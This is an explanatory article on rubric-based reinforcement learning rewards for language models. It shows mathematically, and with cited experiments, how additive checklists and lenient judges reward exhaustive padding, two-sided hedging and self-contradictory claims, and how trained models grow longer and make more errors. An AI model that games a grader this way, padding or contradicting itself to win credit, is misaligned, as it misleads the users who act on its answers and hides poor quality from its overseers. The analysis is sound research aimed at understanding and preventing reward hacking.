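# Exhaustive, hedged and contradictory answers under rewards that count satisfied items

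## How rewards that count satisfied items work

In the training and testing of language models, a rubric is a list of weighted criteria for grading answers to one particular prompt. A second language model, the judge, receives the answer and the rubric and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the weighted share of criteria met. Developers use these scores to compare finished models and, since about 2025, also as rewards in training, where the model shifts towards whatever raises the score. Some answers can score well without being good. An exhaustive answer mentions every plausible point to avoid missing anything on the list. A hedged answer qualifies its claim or adds an alternative, sometimes from real uncertainty and sometimes so that either version can earn credit. A contradictory answer makes claims that cannot all be true and leaves the conflict unresolved.

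### Learning from scores

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to the same prompt. The answers differ because the policy chooses each word partly at random. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The policy learns only from these rewards, without example answers to imitate.

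Much of the work on rubrics uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics problems in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one, so GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, all written for the same prompt. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, as stated in *SVoT* (2026), a paper on spatial reasoning. Four answers with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. The update makes the last two more likely and the first two less likely. A cap on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting far from a reference model help keep the model from changing too abruptly.

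If all four answers score 0.6, the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If three score 0.80 and one scores 0.84, the best answer's advantage is about +1.7, larger than in the first example, because the standard deviation in the denominator is smaller. A small difference in score can therefore produce a large update. Every word of an answer gets that answer's advantage, so a useless sentence in the best answer becomes more likely along with the useful ones.

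### Why checklists

In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a short program that compares the final number with the known result or runs the code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. No such program exists to check an answer to a patient who asks why a foot turns red after surgery. The older solution was a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that reward models come to rely on surface features such as length and formatting, and need large numbers of comparisons. A cheaper method is to ask a judge for a mark from 1 to 10, but this doesn't specify what the mark should measure. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe describes how instructions to judges gradually became more specific until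 each prompt had its own checklist, or rubric.

Gunjal's team at Scale AI, a data company, used the checklist itself as the reward. They had OpenAI models write criteria from reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with about seven or eight criteria per question, and trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 16 sampled answers per prompt. Their best version beat training on plain 1-to-10 scores by up to 31 percent (relative) on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics by physicians. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7 percent. The GPQA-Diamond result is in one respect better evidence, because a multiple-choice test gives no credit for saying more, whereas HealthBench grades with checklists and so favors a policy that has learned to satisfy them.

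In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scaled the idea up to about 110,000 question-rubric pairs covering medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. Their medical and writing rubrics average more than 30 criteria each, partly because in the last step a language model compares two strong answers and writes stricter criteria to separate excellent answers from exceptional ones. They used this data to train a 14-billion-parameter model that scored 69.3 on HealthBench, compared with 67.2 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.

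Results like these explain most of the appeal of rubrics. Shan and Shao (2026) point out another advantage in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*: a single score makes it hard to see why an answer did well, whereas a rubric breaks the judgement into parts that a person can read. Rubrics have since spread to tasks with checkable answers, where, according to another survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), they grade the reasoning that a right-or-wrong reward leaves out.

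### The formula, and a worked example

The usual reward is simple:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

Each criterion counts as either met or not met, and the result lies between 0 and 1 as long as all weights are positive. Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. They also tried implicit aggregation, in which the judge sees the rubric but gives one overall score. It did slightly better in their tests, though most later work adds up criteria. A reward from exact checking is the special case in which the rubric has a single item.

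*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) divides criteria into two kinds. Presence-based criteria are met when the answer contains something, such as a fact, a warning or a required heading, and absence-based criteria are met when it avoids something, such as an error or an invented detail. The paper classes criteria that require the judge to check whether a statement is true as absence-based, because they test for the lack of a mistake.

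In one medical example from RubricHub, a patient who had ankle surgery and recently had the cast removed notices that the foot turns red, without pain, when it rests on the floor. The rubric has 30 items, but a simplified version with five items and rounder weights is enough to show the arithmetic.

| Criterion | Kind | Weight | Met by the short answer below? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that gravity makes blood pool in the lowered foot | presence | 5 | yes |
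| Explains that calf muscles, weak after weeks in a cast, pump less blood back up | presence | 3 | no |
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care, such as calf tenderness or fever | presence | 5 | no |
| Advises telling the surgeon about the colour change | presence | 3 | yes |
| Gives no advice that conflicts with the surgeon's instructions | absence | 4 | yes |

Suppose the policy writes: "Your foot turns red because gravity makes blood pool in it, which is common after ankle surgery. Leg veins have no valves to stop this. Mention the colour to your surgeon at your next visit." The answer meets the first, fourth and fifth criteria, worth 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 points out of 20, so its reward is 0.60. Adding a sentence on warning signs would raise the reward to 0.85, and adding another on the calf muscles would raise it to 1.00.

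The second sentence of that answer is false, because leg veins do have valves. No criterion is about valves, so the sentence doesn't affect the score, and an answer containing it could still get a perfect score.

### Items with negative weights

Many rubrics also list faults and give them negative weights. The fifth criterion would then read "gives advice that conflicts with the surgeon's instructions", with a weight of −4, and a good answer is one that the judge marks as not meeting it.

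There are two common ways to put such an item into the formula. Mahmoud and colleagues award the 4 points to an answer that avoids the fault and keep the total in the denominator at 20. This is equivalent to wording the item positively, as Gunjal and colleagues did in training. The short answer still scores 0.60, and adding a piece of bad advice lowers its score to 0.40. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead subtracts points for the fault, includes only positive weights in the denominator, and clips the final score to the range 0 to 1. The short answer then scores 8 ÷ 16 = 0.50, or 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25 with the bad advice.

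The two versions give the policy identical advantages under GRPO, except when the cut-off at zero changes a score. For a given prompt, one score is the other stretched and shifted, and GRPO removes any stretch and shift when it subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. An answer that meets none of the four positive criteria and also gives bad advice would score −0.25, but the cut-off raises this to 0. A blank answer also scores 0, so the bad advice isn't penalized.

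A negative weight can penalize an answer for leaving something out, rather than for including it. Gunjal's paper prints a seven-item rubric on treating a patient's dangerously acidic blood. Six items have positive weights totaling 22, and the seventh has a weight of −1. The seventh applies when the answer "does not mention" the risks of correcting the acidity too fast, so adding this information avoids the penalty.

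Some teams have dropped penalties altogether. Li and colleagues' model scored 66.2 on HealthBench when trained with positive weights only and 63.2 when trained with penalties added. The researchers attribute the gap to the judge, which was less accurate on negative criteria. Gunjal and colleagues found no difference in a similar comparison (37.2 percent both times) and suspect that the faults their language model had listed were too vague to catch much. Poorly written or poorly judged penalties would produce the same numbers, so neither result shows that penalties are useless in principle. But the results help explain why working rubrics consist mostly of things to include. Presence-based criteria carry about nine-tenths of the weight in the RubricHub material that Mahmoud and colleagues classified. In the full ankle rubric, only one of the 30 items, worth 8 of 228 points, is plainly about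 avoiding something.

### Coverage and precision

The rubric reward measures the weighted share of the rubric's criteria that an answer meets, which *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls rubric recall, or coverage. Its counterpart is precision, the share of the answer's statements that are correct and, in stricter versions, also needed. The paper uses the stricter version, so a true but unnecessary statement lowers precision just as a false one does. Both terms come from the study of search engines. There, precision is the share of a search's results that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search finds, so a search that returns every document has perfect recall.

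The ankle answer has a coverage of 0.60 and a precision of two statements in three, or 0.67. Removing the sentence about valves raises precision to 1 but doesn't change the reward, because the reward sums over the items in the rubric and that sentence corresponds to none of them. Measuring precision requires a sum over the sentences of the answer, so a person or a model has to check each one. Ryu and colleagues do this and combine coverage and precision into one reward, an F-score.

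It is hard to do the same job by adding absence-based items to a rubric. A general item, such as "contains no factual errors", is easy to write, but it is a single yes-or-no item, so an answer with one mistake loses as much as an answer with nine. Specific items are hard to list in full because, as Mahmoud and colleagues describe, a good answer needs a finite set of facts, but there is no limit to the ways an answer can mislead, ramble or get something slightly wrong. For example, someone writing a rubric for the ankle question would be unlikely to think of valves.

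### One verdict per criterion

The judge usually decides each criterion separately. Li and colleagues send it one criterion at a time. Mahmoud and colleagues and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) send the whole rubric in one request, but the judge still returns a yes or no for each item. Mahmoud and colleagues tried both methods on answers that medical experts had already graded, and the judge's agreement with the experts differed by less than 1.5 percentage points between the two methods.

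Because each criterion is judged separately, satisfying one can make up for missing another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that an answer that misses a critical item can recover the lost reward by satisfying easier ones. In the ankle rubric, explaining the calf muscles and advising the patient to tell the surgeon together carry more weight than listing the warning signs that might get a patient with a blood clot to hospital.

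No verdict covers whether two parts of an answer are consistent with each other unless a criterion does. Some criteria do, including one in a RubricHub rubric for a question about how many outcomes are possible when a player turns over two of 26 cards. The expected answer is 650. One item gives 6 of the rubric's 124 points for reasoning without internal contradictions. Another also gives 6 points for mentioning the alternative count of 325, even if the answer then rejects it.

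In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy received only the user's message, and only the judge received the rubric. In a side test, they added the rubric to the policy's instructions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before any rubric training, then scored 0.75 on medical prompts, higher than any trained version scored without seeing the rubric.

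## Why extra claims pay when mistakes cost nothing

In the ankle example, the false sentence about valves did not lower the score, and a sentence on warning signs would have added 5 points. The policy can't predict which of its sentences will match an item, but it doesn't need to if misses aren't penalized, because writing both sentences scores at least as well as writing either one.

### The expected gain from one more claim

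Take a finished answer and add one claim to it. Call p the probability that the claim meets a criterion the answer would otherwise have missed, and w the weight of that criterion. Call q the probability that the claim triggers a penalty, v the size of that penalty, and c whatever the reward charges for the extra length. Then, on average:

expected gain = pw − qv − c

Adding the claim raises the expected reward when p is greater than (qv + c) ÷ w. In a plain rubric reward, v and c are both zero, so the claim changes the expected reward by pw. Because p is a probability and w is a positive weight, the claim at worst leaves the expected reward unchanged.

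Adding many unlikely claims can raise an answer's expected score. Suppose an answer could include 20 more claims, each with a 10 percent chance of matching a 4-point item it has missed. Each claim is worth 0.4 points on average, so including all 20 should add about 8 points, even though about 18 of them will match nothing. With a length penalty of 0.5 points per claim, each would instead lose 0.1 points on average.

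The probability of a penalty, q, is easy to overestimate because it is much smaller than the probability that the claim is false. A false claim loses points only if the rubric has an item that the error violates and the judge notices the error. Suppose a claim has a 30 percent chance of being false, one rubric in ten has an item that covers the mistake, and the judge catches nine such mistakes in ten. Then q is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.027. With a penalty of 4 points, the expected loss is about 0.11 points. If the same claim has a 10 percent chance of earning 4 points, the expected gain is 0.4 points, so including it raises the expected score even though it is three times as likely to be false as to earn anything.

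*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures such gains directly. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how an additive rubric reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a risky test that the patient didn't need changed it by +0.3, and deleting the most important recommendation changed it by −0.9. Neither change was distinguishable from noise, since a harmless paraphrase moved the reward by about 1 point. Naming only the general topic didn't raise the reward either (−0.4). So p is close to zero for vague filler, and the claims that raise the reward are specific ones.

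### Why hiding the rubric makes it worse

If the policy had access to the five-item ankle rubric, it could write those five points and stop, because a sixth would have no chance of earning reward. When the rubric is hidden, any point that a rubric might plausibly list has some chance of earning reward, so including it raises the expected reward as long as wrong points carry no penalty.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about guessing. A test-taker knows that a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, but doesn't know which answer is right. The paper represents this uncertainty as beliefs about how likely each possible grader is, where each grader has its own answer key. Whatever those beliefs are, "I don't know" is never the best response, because some guess always has a chance of being right. *Evaluating large language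 models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three-quarters wrong, yet its accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

That test-taker has to settle on one guess, but an answer graded by a rubric can include several, so the case for saying more is even stronger than the case for guessing. Under any rubric with positive weights and no penalties, adding claims to an answer can't lower its score, whatever the value of p.

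Keeping a rubric secret can encourage answers that cover every possible item, contrary to a common view that secrecy discourages gaming. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies a worker who divides effort between two tasks and alone knows which is easier. If the pay for each task is known, the worker has a reason to concentrate on the easy one. Keeping the worker unsure which task pays more reduces this gaming if the worker dislikes risk, but it also exposes the worker to more risk. Effort is a burden to the worker in that model, so an employer gains when the worker spreads it across both tasks. Under a rubric reward, adding another sentence takes almost no effort, and spreading text across every possible item is the gaming that secrecy would need to prevent.

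### Three strategies on one question

For example, a user might ask, "My laptop stopped charging the day after a software update. Did the update cause it?" The hidden rubric gives 5 points for the correct verdict and fewer for useful checks, such as trying another charger.

An answer that aims for **exhaustive coverage** might list new battery settings, a worn cable, dust in the port, a faulty charger and an aging battery, with a test for each. Every sentence could be true, and the answer would satisfy many of the small items, but it would miss the 5 points if it never gave a verdict.

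An example of **two-sided hedging** is "The update probably caused this, although a cable that failed on the same day would look the same." This may be the best answer anyone could give. *Jagged Judges* (2026) asks a judge model to count an answer as hedged if it includes opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or caveats about its position. The example is a hedge by that definition, but its wording alone can't show whether it reflects real uncertainty or training that rewarded covering both possibilities.

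In a **contradictory assertion**, the policy writes "The update caused the fault, so remove it" and, three paragraphs later, "The update did not cause the fault, so leave it installed." A user can act on the hedge by testing the cable first, but can't follow both of these instructions. A contradictory answer must also contain a false statement, whereas a long list or a hedge may be entirely true.

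### Being 60 percent sure

Let A be the claim that the update caused the fault, and suppose the policy gives A a 60 percent probability. This can mean that A is right on six out of ten similar questions. Suppose also that the judge checks only whether the correct verdict appears anywhere in the answer, and awards the 5 points if it does.

| Answer | Points if A is true (60%) | Points if A is false (40%) | Average |
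|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts A | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Asserts not-A | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Asserts both | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives no verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The contradictory answer scores 2 points more than the best honest guess. In general, asserting both sides gains w(1 − p), where p is now the policy's confidence in the likelier side. The gain is 0.5 points at 90 percent confidence and 2.5 points at 50 percent, so it is largest when the policy is least certain.

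The hedge's score depends on how the judge reads "probably". If the judge accepts any mention of the right verdict, the hedge scores 5 points whichever verdict is right, the same as the contradiction. If the judge credits only the verdict the answer leans towards, the hedge averages 3 points. If the judge requires an unqualified yes or no, the hedge scores 0.

The last row covers an honest "there's no way to tell from this description", which scores nothing unless the rubric has an item for it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests machine-written rubrics on tasks where the evidence doesn't settle the question and an honest answer has to say so. In one recorded case, an answer written to exploit the rubric asserted a definite probability of 0.0 percent and scored 64 points higher than the honest answer. This single case shows that an unsupported claim can raise a score substantially, but not how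 often that happens.

### How large a penalty has to be

One way to make the contradictory answer less attractive is to penalize contradiction itself. With a penalty of k points, asserting both earns 5 − k, while asserting A alone still averages 3, so the penalty must exceed 2 points to make A alone the better choice. If the judge catches only half of all contradictions, the penalty must exceed 4 points.

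The other is to deduct v points for a false claim. Exactly one of A and not-A is false, so asserting both always earns 5 − v. The average for asserting A alone falls to 3 − 0.4v, because A is false 40 percent of the time. The contradictory answer earns more on average until v reaches 3.33.

The expected-gain formula gives the same result. The added claim is not-A, which has a chance of 1 − p of earning w and a chance of p of costing v. Adding it stops paying when

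v > w(1 − p) ÷ p

which is 5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 3.33. This threshold is higher than the 2 points needed for the contradiction penalty because a false-claim penalty also lowers the score of the single guess.

Kalai and colleagues reach the same expression by asking what penalty would make a model answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t. They find that the penalty for an error should be t ÷ (1 − t) for every point that a right answer earns. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. Some exams deduct marks for wrong answers for the same reason. In the laptop case, a penalty of 3.33 on a 5-point item is 0.67 per point, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.4, equal to the policy's confidence in not-A.

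A designer who doesn't know the policy's confidence could set v slightly above w. The threshold is then just above one half, so at most one of two opposite claims can be likely enough to pass it. But a larger penalty also discourages honest guesses. At 60 percent confidence, asserting A alone loses points on average once v passes 7.5, and giving no verdict becomes the best choice. On a coin toss, if the false-claim penalty is low enough that a single guess gains points on average, saying both gains more. At v = 5, all four answers in the table average zero. A penalty on contradiction avoids this problem but doesn't discourage a single confident falsehood.

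Both calculations assume that the score falls by the full deduction, but a minimum score of zero can prevent this. Neither penalty affects lists of true but needless points or carefully worded hedges, which contain no false statements or contradictions.

### Training needs no intent

Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever the reason they scored well. The argument therefore doesn't assume that the policy works out how to beat the judge, although words like "strategy" and "guess" suggest this.

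Suppose GRPO samples four answers to the laptop question. Two assert A, one asserts not-A, and one asserts both. If A is true, the rewards are 5, 5, 0 and 5, so the contradictory answer and the two that assert A each get an advantage of about +0.58, and the one that asserts not-A gets −1.73. If A is false, the rewards are 0, 0, 5 and 5, so the contradictory answer and the one that asserts not-A get +1, and the two that assert A get −1. Over many similar questions, with A true 60 percent of the time, the average advantages are about +0.75 for asserting both, −0.05 for asserting A and −0.64 for asserting not-A. The update therefore favors the contradictory answer and pushes slightly against A, the best single guess, even though nothing in the procedure represents a plan to contradict itself.

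The same process applies to exhaustive coverage. If an extra point matches an item on one prompt in ten, training reinforces including it on that prompt. On the other nine, the extra point leaves the score unchanged, so training does not discourage including it.

### Where the argument can fail

All of this is derived from the reward formula, so it shows which answers would score best but is not evidence that trained models write them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the same warning about its own version of the argument, which concerns the objective and doesn't prove that training reaches it. Whether training does so depends on several premises.

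The table assumed that the judge ignores the text around a matching claim. But judges usually see the whole answer, and a careful one could refuse the points for "the update caused the fault" after reading the later denial. If the judge gives no credit when it notices the conflict, the contradictory answer earns an average of 5 points times the probability that the judge misses it. Asserting A alone earns an average of 5 points times the probability that A is right. Contradiction therefore scores higher on average only if the judge misses conflicts more often than the policy's best guess is correct, which here means more than 60 percent of the time. A judge that reads claims in context can remove the gain from contradiction, and one that also requires a commitment can remove the gain from two-sided hedging. Neither removes the gain from exhaustive coverage, because true points don't undermine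 each other.

There is some reason to expect judges to be lenient. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority vote of a panel of three stronger models. On medical answers, GPT-4o-mini gave credit that the panel refused in 10.3 percent of its verdicts and refused credit that the panel gave in 6.8 percent. For a weaker judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 37.1 and 1.0 percent. In training runs with GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, about a fifth of the wrongly credited items were credited because the judge checked only whether the answer was on the right topic. A hedge that merely mentions the right verdict could earn credit through that kind of mistake. But these figures don't measure how often a judge overlooks an outright contradiction.

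The argument also assumed that false extra claims go unnoticed. If the rubric or the judge catches them, qv is no longer zero, and claims that are likely to be false no longer raise the expected reward. Contradictory assertion loses the most, since one of its claims is always false, while an exhaustive list does better if it includes only points that are probably true. Rubrics differ a good deal in how much they penalize false claims. Absence-based criteria carry 22.5 percent of the weight in HealthBench, according to Mahmoud and colleagues, compared with less than a tenth in RubricHub.

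Writing more may have a drawback even when the reward doesn't penalize length, because training runs limit how much a policy can write, and an answer near the limit has to drop one point to fit in another. Ryu and colleagues trained with a context of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* allowed responses of up to 8,192. A tight limit or an explicit length penalty discourages exhaustive answers but has little effect on contradictory ones, since a contradiction needs only one more sentence. Answers do grow longer under rubric training, but we can't tell from length alone which strategy is responsible.

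The formula also assumes that each criterion earns points separately. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested a reward that groups the same criteria and gives points only when an answer meets every criterion in a group. Suppose a group has five 4-point criteria, and an answer has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the first four. Meeting the fifth then adds 20 × 1/16, or 1.25 points on average, instead of 4. In the paper's editing test, grouping reduced the gain from naming an item from +7.3 to −0.3. Grouping stops answers from earning points by touching on many subjects without completing any. It still rewards answers that cover an entire group, and two-sided claims that help complete one.

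Finally, the policy has to produce such answers often enough to learn from them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* by training a small model on mathematics problems with judges that sometimes accepted junk, such as a lone bracket, as a correct answer. They multiplied how often the model produced each kind of junk by how often the judge accepted it, and called the result its exposure. In all 12 main runs where the model came to exploit the judge, it first exploited the kind of junk with the highest exposure. The kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

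The model rarely produced junk answers on its own, with only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses falling into any of the 14 patterns studied. Runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 training steps, so Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune the model to produce the patterns before reinforcement learning began. Even then, exploitation appeared only on hard problems, where an accepted junk answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward. By analogy, training can be expected to reinforce extra claims most strongly on prompts where the other sampled answers score badly.

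Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar with rubrics. They added a bonus for a known quirk, such as certain words or self-praise, to an otherwise normal rubric reward. In two of eight settings the model never learned to exploit the bonus, they suspect because the rewarded behavior was too rare. The model learned a quirk sooner when that quirk tended to appear in answers that were good anyway. On an instruction-following dataset, it began exploiting favored words, which correlated slightly with success early in training, at step 116, but didn't begin exploiting self-praise, which correlated with failure, until step 478.

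If these results carry over, exhaustive coverage should be the easiest of the three strategies for models to learn in training. Models already add extra points, and answers with more relevant points are often better. Hedges are common too. Flat contradictions are presumably much rarer in a competent model's answers and more often appear in confused ones, so models would probably learn to use them late, if at all, even under a judge that rewards them.

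## Longer answers with more errors under rubric training

In practice, rubric rewards lengthen answers, and the longer answers contain more mistakes. The most detailed measurements come from Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained a small model on medical and science questions. In their medical run with an accurate training judge, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Three stronger models graded the answers with the rubric and preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. The same three models preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they compared whole answers without seeing the rubric, a method called rubric-free judging.

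### Four training runs and a panel

In all four main runs, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on rubrics from RubricHub, using either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in one run and a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, in the other. The other training settings were identical, including a limit of 2,000 tokens per answer.

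A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) evaluated the results but supplied no rewards. On answers from the untrained policy, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on about 92 percent of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science.

The researchers also checked the models against human experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria per subject as met or not met. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights the "met" and "not met" verdicts equally. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, which is within the range found for agreement between human graders in other rubric tests. The strong training judge scored 80 in both subjects, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and about 75 in science.

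This design separates errors by the training judge from gaps in the rubric. If the training judge and the panel disagree when applying the same rubric to the same answer, the training judge is probably wrong. If the panel prefers an answer with the rubric but rejects it without, the rubric probably leaves out something that matters.

### Credit that the panel refused

To measure the first fault, the researchers compared the policy with its earlier self every 25 training steps. Among the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met, they calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend.

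HealthBench scores followed a similar pattern. Under the weak judge, the medical policy improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316.

Across the four runs, the judges wrongly credited 53,447 criteria. In 36 percent of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied but didn't state, and in 29 percent it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same.

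Answers also grew more under the weak judge, to 4.1 times their original length in medicine and 2.4 times in science, compared with 2.8 and 1.6 times under the strong judge. This fits the expected-gain formula, because a lenient judge raises p, the probability that one more claim earns credit. However, two judges and one run for each combination of judge and subject are too few to test the formula.

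Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They sampled ten answers per prompt with the rubric in the policy's instructions, then compared the probability the policy assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as with it. Under the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it did not show that further training had stopped helping.

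### Better with the rubric, worse without it

The rubric-free test is meant to detect the second fault, a gap in the rubric. For each of 500 medical prompts, a panel member was given the question and the answers from the untrained and trained models. It rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, then gave each an overall rating. The researchers repeated every comparison with the answers reversed and averaged the results, because models sometimes favor whichever answer comes first.

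These are the average ratings for the strong-judge medical run, with changes calculated before rounding:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rise in completeness suggests that the trained model did cover more of what the questions called for, but the panel judged that the extra coverage didn't make up for the drawbacks that came with it. Working separately, each of the three panel members preferred the untrained model on 68 to 73 percent of prompts.

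On 432 prompts, the panel's majority picked a winner both under the rubric and in the rubric-free comparison. The two verdicts conflicted on 312 of these prompts. In 304 of those conflicts, the majority favored the trained model under the rubric and the untrained model in the rubric-free comparison.

A stronger training judge reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. In the strong-judge science run, where the two models were closest, the trained model still won only 37.6 percent of rubric-free comparisons.

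### What the policy learned to include

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happens because of what the rubrics reward. In the 12,956 RubricHub criteria they classified, presence-based criteria carry 90.2 percent of the weight and absence-based criteria only 8.6 percent. During training, the weighted share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

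The policy improved most on safety-disclaimer criteria, such as advising the user to consult a healthcare provider before acting. The share it met rose from 25.6 percent to 60.4 percent. These criteria carry about a twelfth of the total weight but account for roughly a fifth of the gain in rubric score.

Rated safety didn't improve, even though the instructions for rubric-free judging define a safe answer partly by its "appropriate caveats". A stock sentence about seeing a doctor can satisfy a disclaimer item in almost any answer, even when the question doesn't call for one. The untrained model's safety rating was already fairly high, so it had limited room to improve. But if the disclaimers were useful, satisfying more than twice as many disclaimer items should have produced some gain.

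Criteria that require a specific fact were harder to satisfy. They make up about half the weight, and the policy's success rate on them rose from 21.1 to 33.7 percent. One of them requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. No stock sentence covers that, so the policy has to recall the fact or happen to mention it while listing others.

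### More claims, with a steady error rate

Longer answers could contain more errors because the policy makes more claims that are equally reliable, or because its claims become less reliable. To examine this, the researchers counted the total and incorrect factual claims in answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training.

Comparing all these answers at once would be misleading because the prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose that during training, coverage on an easy prompt rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while errors rise from 1 to 2. On a hard prompt, coverage rises from 0.2 to 0.4 while errors rise from 5 to 6. Errors increase with coverage on both prompts, but across all four answers, the ones with higher coverage tend to have fewer errors. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

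To avoid it, the researchers subtracted each prompt's own average from every measurement. In the example, coverage on both prompts then goes from 0.1 below average to 0.1 above, while errors go from 0.5 below to 0.5 above. The correlations between these adjusted figures show which quantities changed together on the same prompt. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

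| Criteria met | Total claims | Incorrect claims | Share of claims that are incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-based | 0.44 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| Absence-based | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more claims and more incorrect claims, but the share of incorrect claims was about the same. For example, if one claim in ten is false, an answer with 20 claims contains about two false ones, and an answer with 60 contains about six.

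The correlation with incorrect claims is weak, at 0.20, and accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in their number on a given prompt. Presence-based criteria correlate more strongly with length, at 0.53, while absence-based criteria show no relationship with length.

The drop of 0.85 in rated factual correctness is consistent with the steady error rate, because the ratings depend on the number of errors, not the rate. An answer scores 7 if it has no detectable errors, 5 if it has one or two, 3 if it has three or four and 1 if it has five or more. An answer that triples in length at a constant error rate will therefore usually lose points.

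Someone deciding how far to trust a single sentence needs the error rate, but a patient who may act on any part of the answer has more reason to care about the number of errors.

### The same model on HealthBench

The researchers repeated the analysis on HealthBench, where absence-based criteria carry more of the weight, using the same trained policy and conversations it hadn't trained on. Answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, about 1.7 times as long, and the rubric score rose from 0.212 to 0.308.

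The rubric-free ratings changed in the same direction as before, but by less. Completeness rose by 0.84, while factual correctness fell by 0.42 and conciseness by 1.38. The overall rating fell by 0.24, and safety barely changed. On 718 prompts, the panel's majority reached a verdict both with and without the rubric. It preferred the trained model on 68 percent of these prompts when it used the rubric, but the untrained model on 57 percent when it did not. On the RubricHub prompts, these figures were 86 and 82 percent.

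The correlations were also weaker. Meeting more presence-based criteria correlated at 0.17 with total claims, 0.07 with incorrect claims and −0.01 with the error rate. The paper describes the error rate during training as "generally non-decreasing", so reliability may have declined slightly on this set.

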